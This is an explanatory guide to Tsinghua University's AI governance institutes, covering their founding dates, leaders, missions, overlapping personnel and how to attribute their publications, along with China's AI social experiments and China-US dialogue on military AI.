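# Tsinghua's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance and the university's other AI governance bodies

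## The Tsinghua institutes and centers that work on AI governance

Tsinghua University, in Beijing, has several bodies that study how governments and institutions should manage artificial intelligence. The Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (智能社会治理研究院, THUISG), under Su Jun, studies how AI affects society, mostly inside China. The Institute for AI International Governance (人工智能国际治理研究院, I-AIIG), under Xue Lan, works on rules and cooperation between countries. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded under the former diplomat Fu Ying, studies AI in war and in relations between the great powers. Several of the people who run these bodies are professors at the School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM), a teaching faculty. Tsinghua also has smaller centers whose names differ from those above by only a word or two.

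Some of these terms come from Chinese policy. An *intelligent society* is one that has built AI into work, services and administration. *Social governance* means managing public services, communities and social order within the country. An *AI social experiment* studies how AI affects people and institutions when it is deployed in a real setting, such as a school or a city district. Schools are a common choice. A June 2022 issue of the *Smart Education Newsletter*, from the Ministry of Education's Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base, was about AI social experiments in education and included articles by Su Jun and Xue Lan.

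People at Tsinghua use the phrase "intelligent society governance" in two ways. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance* describes the subject as the influence of AI on social governance, which is a research question about effects. THUISG also co-organized a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in June 2025. IGF's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) defines the phrase as the integration of AI, data analytics and connected devices into public decision-making and administration, which is much closer to a program for using the technology. A THUISG title could use either sense, so it is worth checking the text before quoting it.

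### Founding dates, heads and missions

I-AIIG has the clearest record. According to its overview page, it is a "university-level research institution" that Tsinghua approved in April 2020. Its dean is Xue Lan, a specialist in science and technology policy, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, chairs its academic committee. Its stated mission is research on the theory and policy of global AI governance. It also aims to raise Tsinghua's standing in the field, and it openly seeks to serve Chinese policy by giving "intellectual support for China's active engagement". Xue was still dean in July 2026, when I-AIIG (2026) held a closed-door roundtable on frontier AI in Geneva.

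CISS began working on AI earlier, in 2018, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024). The paper describes this work as research on how AI affects national security and international relations, and on whether countries could agree on common norms. Both authors were affiliated with the center, Xiao Qian as deputy director and Zhu Rongsheng as a non-resident fellow. CISS says it has held an unofficial dialogue with the Washington-based Brookings Institution since October 2019. In October 2025, its director, Da Wei, opened a symposium on AI, security and governance that CISS hosted in Beijing (CISS, 2025).

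SPPM is instead a school, with professors and students, that also houses research centers on subjects ranging from rural studies to philanthropy. It is much older than I-AIIG. Schwarzman College's *薛 澜* (2022), an official profile of Xue Lan, lists him as SPPM's deputy dean, executive deputy dean and finally dean between 2000 and 2018, so the school existed by 2000. SPPM has its own Global Advisory Board, whose 2024 meeting included a forum on public governance "in the Age of Intelligence" (Tsinghua SPPM, 2024).

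According to Tsinghua University's launch notice, THUISG's mission is to provide "theoretical support" for research into AI's impact on social governance around the world. At the launch, Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, said he expected the institute to do experimental work on the "new mechanisms, models and challenges" of an intelligent society, and so help China modernize the way it governs. Su Jun is the institute's dean. The IGF program lists his affiliation as the Institute for Intelligent *Social* Governance, which is the same body.

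### What kind of body each one is

Who approved a body and where it sits are separate matters, and an outsider needs to know both.

The university itself approves a university-level institute, which can recruit across departments but does not necessarily have a large staff of its own. I-AIIG counts both resident and nonresident researchers, and its Chinese site identifies one of its deputy deans as a professor at SPPM, so the same person can belong to a school and help run an institute outside it. An institute's rank also does not determine where its money comes from. The same site sorts I-AIIG's research into government projects, company projects and work that the institute starts itself, so readers have to check an individual report to find out who paid for it. The dean presumably answers to the university's leadership rather than to the dean of a school.

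A center based in a school depends more on its host, and the main example is SPPM's Center for AI Governance. According to Tsinghua SPPM's *Center for AI Governance* (2024), the Beijing Municipal Education Commission approved it as one of the city's research centers for the humanities and social sciences. SPPM houses the center, and six other Tsinghua units support it, including the School of Law and the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The contact details on the center's page are SPPM's. The center also has the city's backing through the commission's approval, which is reflected in its mission to provide theory for "national and capital governance", where the capital is Beijing.

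Tsinghua and Range, a Chinese data-center operator, set up their Joint Research Institute for Intelligent Society in 2023. Tsinghua SPPM's *Tsinghua University-Beijing Tianjin Hebei Range(LangfangDigital Information Co., Ltd. Joint Institute* (2024) describes it as part of SPPM, with Su Jun as president and a team of more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral candidates from fields including automation, computer science and electronics. The IGF program lists Zhou Chaonan as both director of the joint institute and chairman of Range.

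Range sells computing power to the AI industry, so it has a commercial interest in the spread of AI while also being a partner in assessing its social effects. The joint institute's mission includes both that assessment and helping to "accelerate the development and responsible deployment of general artificial intelligence." Neither SPPM nor the IGF program gives the size of Range's contribution or says how much control it has over publications. The partnership does not make the research wrong, but readers should keep it in mind, and citations should name the company.

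Range may also fund people outside the joint institute. According to the captions of the 2025 session, IGF's *Launch Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025), Zhou announced a plan for a Range fund at Tsinghua that would give awards to outstanding students and teachers in intelligent society governance. She did not say the awards would be limited to members of the joint institute.

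### Which kind THUISG is

THUISG is most likely a university-level institute, though Tsinghua's launch notice does not use the term. The notice lists the university as founder and mentions neither a host school nor a company. The senior guest at the launch came from the university's Party committee. The institute also runs a course open to all Tsinghua graduate students, which would be unusual for a center inside one school.

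Tsinghua SPPM's English list of affiliated centers includes the Tsinghua-Range institute, the Center for AI Governance and the Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy (CSTEP), which organizes events with THUISG. The list omits THUISG, I-AIIG and CISS, which also suggests that those three are outside the school.

The web list is weak evidence, though, because an institute could be missing through neglect. The list includes the Center for Youth Moral Education twice and leaves a bracket open in another center's name, so nobody seems to check it closely. Above the individual center pages, SPPM also puts both the Center for AI Governance and the Tsinghua-Range institute under the heading "University Affiliated Research Centers", although both are in the school. The word "university" in a heading or a name therefore does not show that a body is independent of SPPM.

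The links on I-AIIG's home page are even weaker evidence. They lead to CISS, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy and three government ministries, but not to THUISG. The science policy institute may be linked because Xue Lan also directs it, and the lack of a link to THUISG does not show a rivalry.

The Institute for Intelligent Society Governance can safely be attributed to Tsinghua University but not to SPPM, even though the institute's dean is an SPPM professor.

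### Did THUISG begin in 2019 or 2021?

The better source for the institute's founding year gives 2019. In the transcript from dig.watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025), Guo Yong, vice chair of Tsinghua's University Council, said while opening the June 2025 IGF session that the university set up the institute that year. (The transcript labels him "Xunhua Guo", but the IGF program has Guo Yong, which is the name to cite.) The year is unreadable in the forum's own captions. They do record Guo later mentioning "the past 6 years", which also counts back to 2019, but he was then talking about a revival of experimental thinking in governance, so the remark is weak confirmation at best.

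ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)*, an entry in a wiki on internet governance, dates the institute to 2021 without citing a source. Tsinghua's undated launch notice doesn't confirm that year. It describes the institute as "recently established" and appears above a copyright line that ends in 2021, but such lines can stay unchanged for years. I-AIIG's home page, for example, also has a 2021 copyright line, below news from September 2026.

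The social experiments date back to about 2019, so the year Guo gave for the institute may be the year they began. On October 31, 2019, the vice minister of science and technology, Li Meng, told an AI conference in Beijing that the ministry's AI pilot zones served for technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments, and that six cities already had one, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). By August 2020, Su Jun was leading an expert group and had taken part in a seminar on the social experiments in Tianjin's zone, according to Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* (2020). He was therefore involved before 2021, whatever the institute's formal status was then.

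There is also an innocent explanation for the later date. Su Jun said at the IGF session that the Chinese government launched its nationwide program of AI applications, which has 92 experimental bases, in 2021, and a wiki editor could easily have confused that launch with the institute's founding. Or the university may have created the institute in 2019 and launched it publicly later. Both explanations are guesses, and only a dated launch notice in Chinese would decide between them. Until one is found, the date is best given as "2019, according to Guo Yong".

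### Names that are easy to confuse

| Body | Set up | Head | Place in the university | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THUISG | 2019 (Guo Yong); 2021 (ICANNWiki) | Su Jun, dean | Probably university-level | Tsinghua-Range institute |
| Tsinghua-Range institute | 2023 | Su Jun, president; Zhou Chaonan, director | Inside SPPM, joint with Range | THUISG |
| I-AIIG | April 2020 | Xue Lan, dean | University-level | Center for AI Governance |
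| Center for AI Governance | Undated on SPPM's page | Unnamed on SPPM's page | Inside SPPM, with city approval | I-AIIG |
| CISS | By 2018 | Da Wei, director (2025) | Outside SPPM's list | – |
| SPPM | By 2000 | Xue Lan was dean until 2018 | A school of the university | – |

THUISG and the Tsinghua-Range institute are the easiest of these bodies to confuse. They study the same subject, and Su Jun leads both, so his name on a report doesn't show which institute it came from. Tsinghua SPPM also shortens the joint institute's name to "The Institute for Intelligent Society", which is THUISG's name without its last word, but the IGF program lists the two as separate organizers of the same session. A name that ends in "Governance" and mentions no company points to THUISG, while "Joint" or "Range" points to the company-backed institute. Sources also differ on when the joint institute began. The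 dig.watch session report lists its "announcement" among the outcomes of the June 2025 event, but Zhou told the audience at that event that it dated from 2023.

The word "International" in I-AIIG's name distinguishes it from the Center for AI Governance. I-AIIG's partners include UN agencies and foreign universities. The Center for AI Governance, in SPPM, studies the culture, ethics and public understanding of AI, and aims to found a "Beijing School" of AI governance. In a news article, "Tsinghua's AI governance center" could mean either one, and only the original Chinese name or a named researcher will show which.

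In April 2026 the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, opened a Hub for Promoting Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development at Tsinghua. I-AIIG hosts it, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), so it is best understood as a joint venture of that institute rather than a separate Tsinghua center. On July 21, 2026, Tsinghua reported that it had launched the Qingzhi AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) at a ceremony held together with an international academic symposium on AI safety. Judging by its name, this hub works on AI safety, a largely technical field concerned with making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, so questions about policy or regulation belong with the governance bodies.

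## How to tell which body handles which subject

As a rule of thumb based on their missions, THUISG covers AI in Chinese society, I-AIIG covers international rules and UN processes, CISS covers military and security risks between states, and SPPM covers teaching. This is good enough for deciding whom to email first but too rough for a citation, because each institute also does work that falls under another's subject.

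### THUISG and the experimental bases

THUISG draws much of its material from experimental bases, the places and institutions that Chinese ministries have chosen for AI social experiments. The network is a government program. The summary in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) attributes the 92 bases to THUISG's experiments, but in the transcript below it, Guo Yong credits them to the "robust support" of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and other ministries.

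The ministries choose bases field by field, and the local partners then set them up. In 2021, the ministries chose Pingding, a county in Shanxi province, as one of the first ten for urban management, but its base did not open until June 30, 2022, according to China Daily (2022). The county planned to collect and share more data and have its departments work through one coordinated system.

A base in Dalian shows the CAC's role, and who does the work, more clearly. Eight ministries and commissions, including the CAC, approved it, according to Dalian University of Technology's *State Experimental Base for Intelligent Society Governance*. The university and the city's Civil Affairs Bureau have led it since August 2021. It has 88 faculty members, 62 of them researchers, along with legal advisers and a dozen engineers from companies. They study how to run residential communities, focusing on public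 security and emergencies, and advise local officials on whether a decision is likely to cause unrest.

The Dalian base also reports five finished research projects, 38 articles in journals and news media, and 12 policy documents drafted for Party committees and governments. It dates those totals to May 2021, three months before the base existed. Either the date is wrong or the figures cover the team's earlier work, and in both cases they don't measure what the designation achieved.

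Su Jun said at the June 2025 session that, besides its 92 bases, the program had over 2,000 application scenarios (particular uses of AI in particular settings) and about 30,000 participants nationwide. That is roughly 22 scenarios per base and 15 participants per scenario. Su did not define a participant, but 15 is too few to cover everyone who lives or studies where a system is in use, so he was probably counting the people who run the projects. These figures don't show how many scenarios had a comparison group or what the projects found.

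One case came from Tsinghua's own base, whose co-director, Dou Guimei, is the principal of Tsinghua University Primary School. The school has a data platform, solar power and a "smart" sports field for tracking its environment and use of resources. Teachers use AI to help plan lessons, and pupils have sent a proposal for low-carbon campuses to more than 10,000 students around the world. Digital Watch's report of Dou's talk describes the equipment and activities but gives no measured effect on energy use or learning.

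### The national guidelines

Guo also told the session, on June 24, 2025, that national guidelines for intelligent society would be public "soon". The CAC's secretariat and the general office of the State Administration for Market Regulation had already released them on June 10, according to SESEC's *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a policy database, gives the same date. Guo may have been reading from a speech written weeks earlier.

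The two government offices issued the guidelines, *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (dated April 2025), and should be cited as their source, although Guo mentioned research by Tsinghua and the China National Institute of Standardization in connection with them. The guidelines set out principles and a plan for future standards, and describe the AI social experiment as the key method of the experimental bases.

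An experiment under the guidelines has three stages. First, the organizers pick a technology and a setting, and divide the work among a party that hosts the system, one that does the research and one that builds the technology. The three parties write a plan together, which must include a warning mechanism for ethical risks, an emergency plan and any necessary ethics review. Next, the researchers decide what to measure. To study an effect on people's movements, for example, they might use a figure for how people travel. They draw a sample, set up experimental and control groups, and collect data from observation, questionnaires and digital records. In the last stage, they turn the results into technical standards and policy advice, and evaluate the experiment itself.

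Most of this is ordinary social science. The control group matters most, since a school or district that adopts AI is usually changing other things at the same time. The main weakness is a lack of independence, because the system's builder helps design its test and the results go back to the organizations concerned, with no duty to publish them. Outsiders are therefore likely to see successes more often than failures.

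The guidelines cover planned standards in nine fields, including health, elderly care, sport and the courts. The standards for local communities would cover mediation software, smart village administration, security monitoring and digital points schemes for residents. The label "AI's effects on society" is therefore broad enough to include some work on tools for managing and watching people.

Digital Policy Alert files the guidelines under "testing requirement", which is too strong a label. Local governments, research institutes and companies may use them for reference, and they can serve as a norm for building the bases.

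### I-AIIG at the United Nations

I-AIIG's calendar for 2026 fits the working rule closely. On July 6, it and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance co-hosted an official side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The event covered how scientific collaboration could connect global evidence on AI safety with local conditions. On September 23, during the UN General Assembly, experts met at the United Nations University's policy research center in New York for a session on governing AI "in the real world". I-AIIG also lists a session at WSIS 2026, a UN-backed meeting on the information society, about putting a UN regulation on automated driving into practice. These events are good evidence of what the institute works on but not of its influence, because hosting a side event does not give anyone a part in the negotiations.

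The United Nations University (UNU) hub at Tsinghua is a longer commitment, with a mission to study AI's ethical problems and give countries of the Global South practical help with them. Liang Zheng, a vice dean of I-AIIG, coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. According to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, the two sides will jointly study AI risk monitoring and ethical evaluation, and publish in a UNU book series with Springer. Most of this was still a plan when the hub launched in April. Papers from the hub will be joint work by UNU and I-AIIG, so citations should name both.

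The hub also plans a dual master's degree and UNU internships. Under the rule, teaching belongs to SPPM, but the launch notice does not name the Tsinghua school that would award the degree, so a prospective student should ask both the hub and SPPM.

### CISS and talks between rival powers

CISS's best-known AI project is its Track II dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials. It grew out of a session on AI at a peace forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying. The first round followed in October. There had been 11 rounds by January 2025, when speakers from both sides described the project in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). By June 2026, there had been 14.

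Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organizers feared an arms race in which each side misread the other's intentions. They began with two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had also started bilaterally and then spread. Xiao Qian of CISS described three tasks: identifying risks, looking for common rules on military AI, and writing a shared glossary, which came out in August 2024. The talks on military AI covered details such as how a system identifies targets, what data it learns from and whether its use complies with international law.

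The dialogue's effect is harder to judge. The experts agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, told the webinar that this progress came from the glossary. As a funder, he has reasons to credit the dialogue's work. The two governments had also held their own meeting on AI in May 2024, and either could have reached the principle without help. Xiao thought, more modestly, that the talks had built trust among the experts but that tension between the countries had limited what they could achieve.

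CISS also holds dialogues between Chinese and European experts on how AI affects international security. It held four in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organization, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the center's June 2026 report, contains five essays. It came out after the Chinese and American leaders agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI, and it focuses mostly on small things the two governments could do without trusting each other much.

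Xiao Qian worries that one side will mistake a malfunction for an attack, and wants better communication about serious AI incidents. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, makes a more specific proposal for a channel used only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. Dong Ting similarly suggests that when fake videos appear, the governments consult for a few hours before they respond politically. She compares this to the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which gave leaders time without settling any dispute.

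Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would rather persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and perhaps extend it to other strategic weapons. The remaining essay, by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, compares how the United States and China approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. Lu sees the United States concentrating on ever more capable models from a few companies and China on spreading AI through infrastructure and industry, but he ranks neither approach above the other.

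The proposals are sensible, but they depend on the two governments being willing to share information in a crisis, when they will trust each other least. Qi concedes that recognizing a common risk does not by itself stop a cycle of suspicion. CISS also takes commissions from Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, though the report does not attribute this volume to any of them.

### Teaching at SPPM

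SPPM's role is clearest in the national student contest it founded in 2016, in which teams write up and analyze a real case of Chinese public policy. Nearly 20,000 students from more than 700 universities have taken part. The 2026 contest is about intelligent social governance. Its registration notice, Tsinghua University's *清华大学 2026 年中国智能社会治理公共政策案例分析大赛报名通知* (2026), lists suggested topics such as public services, platform regulation, digital addiction and good practice at the experimental bases. The best cases may be added to SPPM's teaching collection or used in materials for a textbook on the subject.

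The notice also profiles each organizer. THUISG's profile gives its founding date as November 2019, which supports the year Guo Yong gives over the one on ICANNWiki.

### Where the rule fails

Like I-AIIG, THUISG and CISS work in UN settings, so the subject of a UN project is a better guide than the venue. Disarmament and armed conflict point to CISS, and general rules for AI point to I-AIIG. THUISG took its work on AI in daily life to the IGF. Even the foreign speaker, Ahmed Elsabbagh of Ain Shams University in Egypt, talked about students who cheat with AI and staff who use it to write research proposals. CISS works with the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, whose head of security and technology spoke at CISS's October 2025 symposium. Xue Lan of I-AIIG spoke there too.

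People outside CISS also work on relations with the United States. Xue Lan joined a discussion on Capitol Hill in May 2026, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. In the CISS report, Sun Chenghao wants China and the United States to talk about unemployment, retraining and unequal access to technology. These sound like THUISG's subjects, but he treats them as topics for diplomacy and does no research on Chinese workplaces or schools.

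The overlap between I-AIIG and THUISG is more serious. *The decision-making by citizens*, a paper listed by I-AIIG, compares two kinds of automated programs that answer people who contact a government office, those that follow fixed rules and those that learn from data. Citizens made less contact when AI answered, and the drop was larger with programs that learn from data. A city that installs a chatbot to seem more approachable might therefore hear from fewer residents. The listing gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so anyone who needs a figure would have to check the journal article.

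This study is about how AI affects people's dealings with their government, so under the rule it should be THUISG's. So should another paper on the same list, about what the public knows about AI and expects from it. A third paper, about why some governments adopt AI more than others, fits I-AIIG better. For research on citizens and public services, the subject doesn't show which of the two institutes is responsible, so a reader has to check the authors' affiliations.

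### Classifying a document

A signature or funding statement showing which body issued or commissioned a document is stronger evidence than the document's subject. In a Chinese notice, the signature usually comes at the end, above the date. If a document has neither, readers can make a first guess from the subject and check it against the intended audience. Work for Chinese officials and local governments is more likely to come from THUISG, work for UN delegates from I-AIIG, and work for foreign diplomats and defense experts from CISS. Material for students suggests SPPM.

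The competition notice shows why the order matters. The competition should be attributed to SPPM, with THUISG as a co-host. Its subject falls within THUISG's area, and THUISG is one of four hosts, but the audience is mainly students, SPPM's case center runs the contest, and SPPM signed the notice.

The paper on automated responders covers a subject that suggests THUISG, and its academic audience does not show which body produced it. The only institutional evidence is its place on I-AIIG's list, and such a list can include work that a researcher did while employed elsewhere. It is safest to cite the authors by name and add I-AIIG only if the article gives it as their affiliation.

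The June 2026 report is a simpler case. CISS published it, its subject is security between two powers, and its readers make or study policy in both countries. The report as a whole can be credited to CISS, but a quotation should be credited to the essay's author, since Qi and Lu list other universities as their employers.

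## How to trace people who hold posts in several bodies

Most of the people who link these bodies have a role at I-AIIG. Its dean, Xue Lan, and one of its vice deans, Liang Zheng, are also professors at SPPM. Its other vice dean, Xiao Qian, is deputy director of CISS. Su Jun of THUISG is also an SPPM professor, and I-AIIG lists him as an academic member. A search of the bodies' public pages found nobody with posts at both THUISG and CISS.

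The table shows who holds each post and the date of the latest source for it. If the date is old, the person may still hold the post, but it needs another check before anyone cites it as current.

| Person | THUISG | I-AIIG | CISS | SPPM | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | – | Dean (summer 2026) | Academic committee (April 2020) | Professor (undated); dean 2008–2018 | Dean of Schwarzman College (summer 2026); chair of the National Expert Committee on AI Governance (summer 2026); director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (2022) |
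| Su Jun | Dean (December 2021); still affiliated in June 2025 | Academic member (undated, 2020 or later) | – | Professor (April 2024) | Director of the university's think tank center (April 2024); president of the Tsinghua-Range institute (April 2024); deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (undated, probably before 2020) |
| Liang Zheng | – | Vice dean (April 2026) | – | Professor (February 2025) | Director of the Center for AI Governance (February 2025); deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (February 2025) |
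| Xiao Qian | – | Vice dean (September 2026) | Deputy director (September 2026) | – | Dean of Tsinghua's Office of International Affairs (undated) |
| Fu Ying | – | Honorary dean (December 2020) | Founding chair (September 2025 or later) | – | – |
| Sun Hao | Assistant to the dean (about 2026) | – | – | Assistant professor (about 2026) | Research director at Tsinghua's experimental base for education (about 2026) |

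A claimed link can be checked by looking for the person on the staff pages of both bodies, and then for a recent dated page that gives the post. Staff pages are often undated and can go years without an update. An undated biography can be no older than the newest prize, job or publication it mentions. If it leaves out a major post, that suggests it was written before the person took the post.

### Management, advice and honorary titles

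The same person can hold posts in two bodies that have no managers in common. I-AIIG's leadership page lists three people, the dean and two vice deans, who presumably run the institute.

Its academic committee, under Andrew Yao, is a looser group. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* lists Ya-Qin Zhang, who headed Tsinghua's AI industry institute in 2020, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Su Jun also has a seat, but that is no more reason to credit an I-AIIG report to THUISG than Russell's seat is to credit one to Berkeley.

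Honorary titles show even less about who runs a body. A professorship shows where someone teaches, but not who commissioned their research.

### Xue Lan

Xue trained in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to Tsinghua in 1996. He was SPPM's dean from 2008 to 2018, according to Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan*, which still lists him as a professor there. The current dean is Zhu Xufeng, according to Tsinghua University's *Zhu Xufeng*. But Georgetown University's *Xue Lan*, an undated biography, still lists Xue as dean, so anyone relying on it would think he runs both SPPM and I-AIIG.

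His main current posts are easy to confirm. In summer 2026, Pekingnology introduced him as dean of I-AIIG, dean of Schwarzman College (a Tsinghua college for master's students from around the world) and chair of China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, a government body. Fu recounts in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the committee in February 2019 and that the committee issued eight principles for AI.

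Foreign readers may take Xue's remarks as official Chinese policy, so it matters which title he used. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) introduces him as dean of I-AIIG for his appearance on Capitol Hill, and a citation should do the same. I-AIIG dates the event to April 30, 2026, while Pekingnology puts it in May. The institute's date is probably right, since it is exact and comes from a notice published two weeks later.

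Xue also directs the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, which is easy to mistake for I-AIIG because Xue and Liang help lead both. Xue is dean of I-AIIG, and Liang is vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of the science policy institute. The science policy institute is much older, is located in SPPM, and studies innovation, science policy and higher education in general. Tsinghua SPPM says the institute was founded in 2003 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology, and has more than 10 dedicated researchers and over 40 research fellows. A paper on AI policy by Xue and Liang could come from either institute or neither.

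Xue Lan's link to CISS is advisory. CISS's *XUE Lan* (2020) places him on its academic committee, and CISS's *Experts*, an undated list, includes the dean of Schwarzman College, a post he holds. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, CISS's American partner in its Track II dialogue, but that title alone doesn't show that he takes part in the talks.

### Su Jun

Su's posts at THUISG and SPPM are well documented. Song and Luan (2021), in *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*, call him dean of the "Institute Of Intelligence Society Governance", another English version of THUISG's name. Tsinghua University lists him as full-time faculty in SPPM's Institute of Politics and Policy. In April 2024, SPPM also described him as director of the "Center of Tsinghua Think Tanks".

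This think tank center belongs to the university. SPPM has a separate Think Tank Research Center, which Zhu Xufeng directs, but an older biography of Su uses the same English name for the university's center. The director's name is the quickest way to tell them apart.

The older biography is I-AIIG's *SU Jun*, the page that lists him as an academic member. It also lists him as deputy director of Xue's science policy institute and director of CSTEP, one of SPPM's centers. The page is undated, but the text was probably written between 2015 and 2019. The latest year it mentions is 2015, when Su won a research prize. It describes the think tank center as still "in preparation" and leaves out THUISG, which dates from November 2019.

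I-AIIG did not exist until April 2020, so it must have reused an older biography when it made the page. The two posts therefore rest on different evidence, and the page shows only that I-AIIG counted Su as an academic member at some point after that date. Su's page comes between those of Stuart Russell and Yolanda Gil, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which suggests that he belongs to the same group of advisers. It is unclear whether he is still a member.

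Su's deputy directorship appears only in the reused text, so it may have ended years ago. Liang was a deputy director of the science policy institute in February 2025, but Su may also have been one, since an institute can have several. Until a newer source turns up, Su's deputy post is best left out of any description of how THUISG and I-AIIG are connected today.

Sun Hao, whom Tsinghua SPPM lists in English as Hao Sun, is a better sign of what THUISG and SPPM share in practice. He is an assistant professor at SPPM, where he earned his doctorate. At THUISG, he is assistant to the dean and an assistant research fellow. He also directs the research department at Tsinghua's experimental base for education. His profile includes a book chapter from 2026, so the profile is recent. An assistant to the dean presumably does regular work for the institute, whereas senior professors in China often hold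 titles that take little of their time.

### Liang Zheng's four titles

Liang has a doctorate in economics from Nankai University and works on innovation policy, intellectual property and technical standards. An article he wrote in February 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell which body, if any, an author speaks for.

Liang's *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (2025) first appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and the university's think tank center reposted it on February 13. The author note at the end gives him four posts:

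- vice dean of I-AIIG
- director of the Center for AI Governance
- deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy
- professor at SPPM

The center's introduction uses only the first.

Liang argues in the article that Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" that shut others out of talks on AI, and that China offers a more open approach through the United Nations. The introduction probably calls him vice dean of I-AIIG because the institute works on international rules. But he never mentions I-AIIG in the article or claims to give its view, so the argument should be attributed to him, with "vice dean of I-AIIG" as a description of who he is. It should not be credited to the think tank center, which only reposted the article.

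The article could be treated as I-AIIG's position if the institute had published it under its own name, or if Liang had written that he was speaking for the institute. It is still some evidence of how people at I-AIIG think, since a vice dean is unlikely to contradict his own institute on its main subject in a national newspaper. But it doesn't show that his colleagues agreed with him or saw the article before it was published.

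The titles given also depend on the publisher. In March 2024, SPPM reposted an interview with Liang by CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. CGTN's English text uses only his I-AIIG title. SPPM's introduction adds his professorship and puts it first, and the caption lists all four of his posts, again starting with SPPM. The first title in a Chinese byline may therefore depend more on which website published the piece than on the work itself.

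A post that is missing from one page may still be real. I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng* leaves out the Center for AI Governance, although the interview caption and the author note include it. Outside reports can also get a title wrong. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* calls Liang "director" of I-AIIG, which is Xue's job. The writer may have been thinking of the Center for AI Governance, which Liang directs.

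Sometimes Liang clearly acts for I-AIIG. On April 1, 2026, he led an I-AIIG delegation to the company Leju Robotics. The institute organized the visit and he went as its vice dean, so the visit can be credited to I-AIIG.

### Xiao Qian and Fu Ying

Xiao Qian is the strongest link between I-AIIG and CISS because she has a management post in each. Both institutes confirm this on their pages titled *XIAO Qian*. Neither page is dated, but CISS listed both posts in April 2025, in *XIAO Qian Attends Academic Exchange on Artificial Intelligence in Geneva*. It listed them again on September 3, 2026, above its Chinese translation of her *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

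Readers who see her work only in English could easily miss the connection. The original version of that article, in the American magazine Foreign Policy, gives only her CISS post, as does China-US Focus' *Xiao Qian*, a page that collects her articles up to May 2026. CISS is the natural affiliation for a writer on China-US relations, and the shorter byline doesn't mean she has left I-AIIG.

In the Foreign Policy article, she proposes that the two governments name contact points for AI emergencies. As with Liang's article, the proposal is her own, and CISS presents it as hers in its introduction to the translation.

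Xiao worked for China's foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, including at its embassies in Russia and Britain. In 2015, she joined the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress. Fu Ying also chaired that committee at one time. Xiao moved to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped set up both institutes. The institutes have therefore shared a manager since I-AIIG began, which makes cooperation easier, but a CISS project isn't necessarily an I-AIIG project.

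Fu Ying's titles look more powerful than Xiao's but are less useful for working out who runs the two institutes. Fu was a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines. Tsinghua University (2020) called her honorary dean of I-AIIG when she spoke at the institute's first forum that December, but she is not on its leadership page. Her bylines in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025) and a later essay on AI and the major powers give only her CISS title. The honorary post may have ended, or she may leave it out.

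"Founding chair" describes Fu's part in starting CISS. The center's director is Da Wei, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*. Fu's two titles don't show that she controls both institutes. She may still have a lot of influence, but a list of posts can't measure it.

### THUISG and CISS

CISS's list of experts includes a law professor, the dean of the School of Social Sciences and several scholars from outside Tsinghua, but nobody with a THUISG title. Neither Su Jun's biographies nor Sun Hao's profile mentions CISS. CISS and THUISG could still share a researcher or an adviser, which can't be checked without a THUISG staff list.

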